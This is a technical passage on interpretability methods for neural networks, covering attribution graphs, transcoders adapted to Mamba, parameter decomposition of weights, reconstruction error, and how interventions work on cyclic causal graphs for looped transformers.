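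Freezing attention leaves the choice of token unexplained. If $A_{ts}$ is 0.4 on one prompt and 0.8 on another, the contribution doubles, but no node in the graph accounts for the change. This gap would be serious for IOI, because the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small work by changing the name movers' queries. A graph with frozen attention could show that "Mary" was copied but omit the mechanism that selected "Mary" over "John".

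The transcoders in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* leave another gap because they keep only the 1,024 strongest features at each step. The linear formula applies to the selected features, but it can't explain why another feature narrowly missed the cutoff.

Attribution graphs need fewer of the five graph conditions than ACDC does. Each graph describes one prompt and needs no corrupted run, so two runs have to match only when someone tests the graph by patching. The wiring has to stay fixed only for that prompt. One could freeze an expert router's choices or the hyper-connection weights along with the attention weights. But the method still relies on an additive residual stream and an acyclic order.

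*DifFRACT* suggests how transcoders might handle a component that runs several times. FLUX.1[schnell] is a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by running the same network at successive steps. The transcoders for its MLPs take the step $t$ as a second input, so one transcoder can be used for an MLP at every step. In a looped transformer, transcoders could take the loop number instead, but the attribution graph would still need a separate node for a feature in each loop.

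### Transcoders for Mamba

A 2026 blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, adapts transcoders to state-space models. A Mamba layer has no separate MLP, so each transcoder approximates a whole layer. The post appears to have no accompanying paper.

Imitating a Mamba layer with a transcoder is harder than imitating an MLP. An MLP's output at a token depends only on the residual stream at that token, while a Mamba layer's output also depends on its state. The transcoder in the post reads only the stream at one token, so if two texts produce the same vector there but different states, the transcoder gives the same output for both, although the real layer may not.

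To trace information between tokens, the post therefore goes back to the real layer. It uses the unrolled sum for the state and treats each channel as a separate head. The contribution of channel $h$ at token $s$ to feature $i$ at token $t$ is

$$C_t^{(h)} \Big(\prod_{j=s}^{t} \bar A_j\Big)\, \bar B_s\; x_s^{(h)}\, e_i^{(h)},$$

where $x_s^{(h)}$ is the channel's input and $e_i^{(h)}$ is one entry of the feature's encoder direction. The method freezes the factors before $x_s^{(h)}$. The graph therefore doesn't show when a token matters because it changed what the layer forgets.

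The formula has two apparent errors. The product should start at $s+1$, because a token's decay factor applies only to what the layer wrote at earlier tokens. With decay factors of 0.5, an input written one token earlier should keep half its strength, but the printed formula leaves a quarter. The formula also omits the projections that map the stream to the channels and back, so it treats entry $h$ of the stream as channel $h$.

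The post treats the convolution and the output gate as multipliers, each equal to the value after the operation divided by the value before it. This can fail for the convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens. If the current token's value is 0 and the previous token's is 2, the convolution might output 1, and no multiplier turns 0 into 1. The author calls the approximation crude but expects the state to do most of the mixing between tokens. However, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that in larger Mamba models, the convolution shifts names by one token before the layer stores them.

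The worked example uses a four-layer Mamba model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". If a sentence about eating toast for breakfast comes first, it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 (counting from zero) activates on the last token. The tracing algorithm finds a path from the embedding of "eat", through channel 920 of layer 0, to this feature.

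Artificially activating the feature on "I'm so" changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry" and also made the model write stories about food. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but it doesn't test the path that leads to the feature. The post reports no experiment that blocks channel 920 or replaces its input at "eat".

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

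Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights into parts, of which only a few should be necessary on any one input. One can write a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the other parts leave over. Given an input $x$, part $c$ measures how far $x$ points along $v_c$ and writes that amount of $u_c$. If $v_c = (0, 1)$ and $x = (3, 0)$, the part contributes nothing, so we could remove it for this input without changing the result.

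*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which uses gradients to estimate which parts matter and runs the model with only the top few. The method assumes that a network's mechanisms add up linearly in its weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same goals but tests parts by removing a random fraction of each. Both papers worked mainly with toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model.

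In their version, a second network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each part at each token position. The experimenter then runs the model with altered weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top} + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

where $m_\Delta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may have any strength between 0 and 1. Leaving out some extra terms and averaging, training minimises

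$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{altered}) + \lambda \sum_c |g_c|^p.$$

The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones, and the second lowers the importances. Bushnaq and colleagues choose some of the strengths $m_c$ at random and others by gradient ascent, which searches for the combination that changes the predictions most. Other terms keep $\Delta$ small and penalize parts that are necessary for many different inputs.

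The predictions have to hold for every permitted combination because parts can cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one shifts it by 5, so both must be treated as important.

The same requirement rules out a trivial solution in which each training text has its own part that reproduces the model's output on that text alone. These parts would amount to a lookup table, unrelated to how the model works. Training can't settle on this solution because the parts for other texts also switch on at random strengths and spoil the prediction.

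### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer, excluding the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these are in use, and on average 205 are important at any one token. The table gives the model's loss when it runs with different selections of parts, always without $\Delta$. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

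| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts reproduce the weights well, but the selected parts alone perform only as well as the original model did early in training. Parts with zero importance also can't be removed without effect, since including random fractions of them lowers the loss.

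The adversarial test gives a worse result. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 when the search for damaging combinations takes 20 steps, 25.3 when it takes 160, and 40.2 when it takes 320. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the decomposition is less robust than they would like, but argue complete robustness may be too strict a standard, because an adversary can combine small amounts of noise from many inactive parts.

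The decomposition also provides evidence against using attention heads as units. One part of layer 1's query matrix and one part of its key matrix together produce attention to recent tokens in several heads, not only in head 1, the model's most typical previous-token head. Removing the interaction between these two parts eliminated this attention in every head that had a substantial amount of it. A graph with one node per head would split this mechanism across several nodes, each of which also has other functions.

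Bushnaq and colleagues find circuits by using gradients to draw edges between the parts. Like EAP, this can underestimate effects where the gradient is close to zero, as when a head already gives almost all its attention to one token. The edges also don't explain how the parts interact inside non-linear functions.

### One set of parts for every loop

Bushnaq and colleagues say that parameter decomposition can be applied to any architecture. The method needs weight matrices and gradients, but not heads or an additive residual stream. Their main test is on an ordinary transformer, so the claim about other architectures is supported mostly by how the method is defined.

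The argument is fairly strong for a looped transformer, because the model uses the same weights in every loop and one set of parts can cover them all. Each part's importance can still vary from loop to loop. Bushnaq and colleagues already do something similar with text. They use one set of parts for every token position, but each position has its own importances.

Suppose a block uses part P to move one step along a path and part Q to move two steps. On one prompt, P might have an importance of 1 in loops 1 to 3 and 0 afterwards, while Q has an importance of 0 in loops 1 to 3 and 1 afterwards. This would show that the loops share machinery but use it differently. A search over an unrolled component graph could find the two groups of loops but might assign the same heads to both, because the graph treats each head as one unit regardless of what the head does.

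Loops would also make the robustness test harder to pass. Removing a supposedly unimportant part might shift the state by 0.2 in each of eight loops. These shifts add up to 1.6 unless later loops shrink them. If a loop preserves its state, its decomposition might therefore fail the test even if each removal does little harm in any single loop.

Parameter decomposition avoids having many copies of a unit, but it does not order the computation. Edges between the parts would still form cycles unless the graph is unrolled.

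### Reconstruction error and arbitrary choices

Heads and MLPs have a clear advantage over learned units because their outputs add up exactly to the residual stream. An SAE or transcoder only approximates the activations it models. *Causal Abstraction* points out that an SAE with no reconstruction error would be an exact change of variables, but that in practice the error is never zero. The experimenter also chooses the number of features, the sparsity penalty and the training data, and these choices affect which features exist. As the number of features grows, one broad feature can split into several narrow ones.

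The usual fix for reconstruction error is to add it back. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes error terms specific to each prompt. If an MLP outputs (2, 1) and its transcoder outputs (1.8, 1.3), the error term is (0.2, −0.3), and adding it to the transcoder's output gives the MLP's output exactly.

But adding an error term would make the output exact for any transcoder. One that always output zero would have an error term of (2, 1), and the graph would still reproduce the model's output while explaining nothing about the MLP. An exact output is therefore no evidence of good features, and we need to know how much of the effect on the output comes from error terms. The error terms are also computed on the unpatched run. If an experimenter changes an upstream feature, the transcoder's error may change, but the saved term stays the same.

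Feature splitting seems less of a problem for parameter decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. In their initial comparison, parameter decomposition also gave a lower loss than transcoders at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both with the same objectives.

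A defender of learned units can also reply that using heads is a choice too. Head outputs add up exactly, yet head 1.4 of the docstring model performs two functions, and the previous-token mechanism above spans several heads. Exact addition is useful for patching, but it is weak evidence that a unit corresponds to one mechanism. Reconstruction error is still a drawback of features, so using them is justified only if they allow more accurate predictions about interventions.

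### What an intervention on a cyclic graph means

A folded graph still has cycles when its units are features or weight parts. *Causal Abstraction* defines interventions without requiring an acyclic order. In its framework, a causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, and a solution is any assignment of values that satisfies all the equations. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and solve the equations again.

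The variables can be units other than heads or neurons. The paper treats units as separate if interventions on different units give the same result in either order and a second intervention on the same unit overrides the first. Heads meet both conditions, and so do orthogonal directions in an activation vector.

An acyclic model has exactly one solution because we can compute its variables in order, but a cyclic model may have none or several. In an example from the paper, $X$ is a number from 0 to 9 and $Y$ is true or false. $X$ equals 6 if $Y$ is true and 0 otherwise.

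- If $Y$ is true when $X$ is at most 5, there is no solution. A true $Y$ makes $X$ equal to 6, which makes $Y$ false, which makes $X$ equal to 0, which makes $Y$ true again.
- If $Y$ is true when $X$ is greater than 5, there are two solutions. Either $X$ is 6 and $Y$ is true, or $X$ is 0 and $Y$ is false.

Intervening to set $Y$ to true breaks the cycle in both cases and leaves one solution, $X = 6$. An intervention can therefore have a definite result even if the original model does not.

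The paper gives no general condition for a cyclic model to have one solution, and refers readers to work by Bongers and colleagues on causal interpretations of such models. A linear loop $h = Jh + b$ has exactly one solution when $I - J$ is invertible. The scalar loop $h = h + 1$ fails this condition and has no solution. A non-linear loop $h = F(h)$ has exactly one solution if $F$ always shrinks the distance between two states by at least a fixed factor. Running the loop from any starting state then converges to that solution. A patch can change $J$ or $F$, so we have to check the patched model as well as the original.

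The paper proves only limited results for cyclic models. One theorem shows that if a change of variables loses no information, as when rotating an activation vector, each intervention on the new variables has a counterpart on the old ones with matching solutions. The proof doesn't assume an acyclic model, so it also applies when there are no solutions or several. Rotating the activations of a looped model therefore can't turn an ambiguous intervention into a definite one.

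*Causal Abstraction* defines patching between two runs, which it calls an interchange intervention, only for acyclic models. The operation sets a variable to the value it has on another input, and if the model has two solutions on that input, it is unclear which value to insert. The paper treats path patching as a version in which one patched run supplies the values for another. It therefore provides more general terms for describing patching but does not extend path patching to folded graphs.

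The paper uses bubble sort to show how to fold a repeated computation correctly. This algorithm repeatedly passes through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The detailed model has separate variables for each pass and no cycles. The paper merges all the variables for one position in the list into a single variable, whose value is the whole history of that position. The merged variables depend on one another in both directions, so the graph becomes cyclic.

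We can treat a head in a looped transformer the same way, by giving it one node whose value is the list of its outputs in all eight loops. The folded graph has cycles, but its equations still have one solution, because we can compute the list entries in the order of the unrolled graph. Intervening on the node sets all eight outputs, much like patching every copy of the head with the corrupted value from the matching loop.

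The bubble sort example goes further and keeps only the final value of each history. The equivalent for a looped transformer would be to keep only the state at the fixed point. This suits models that settle, such as Huginn, but is not suitable for Ouro-1.4B.
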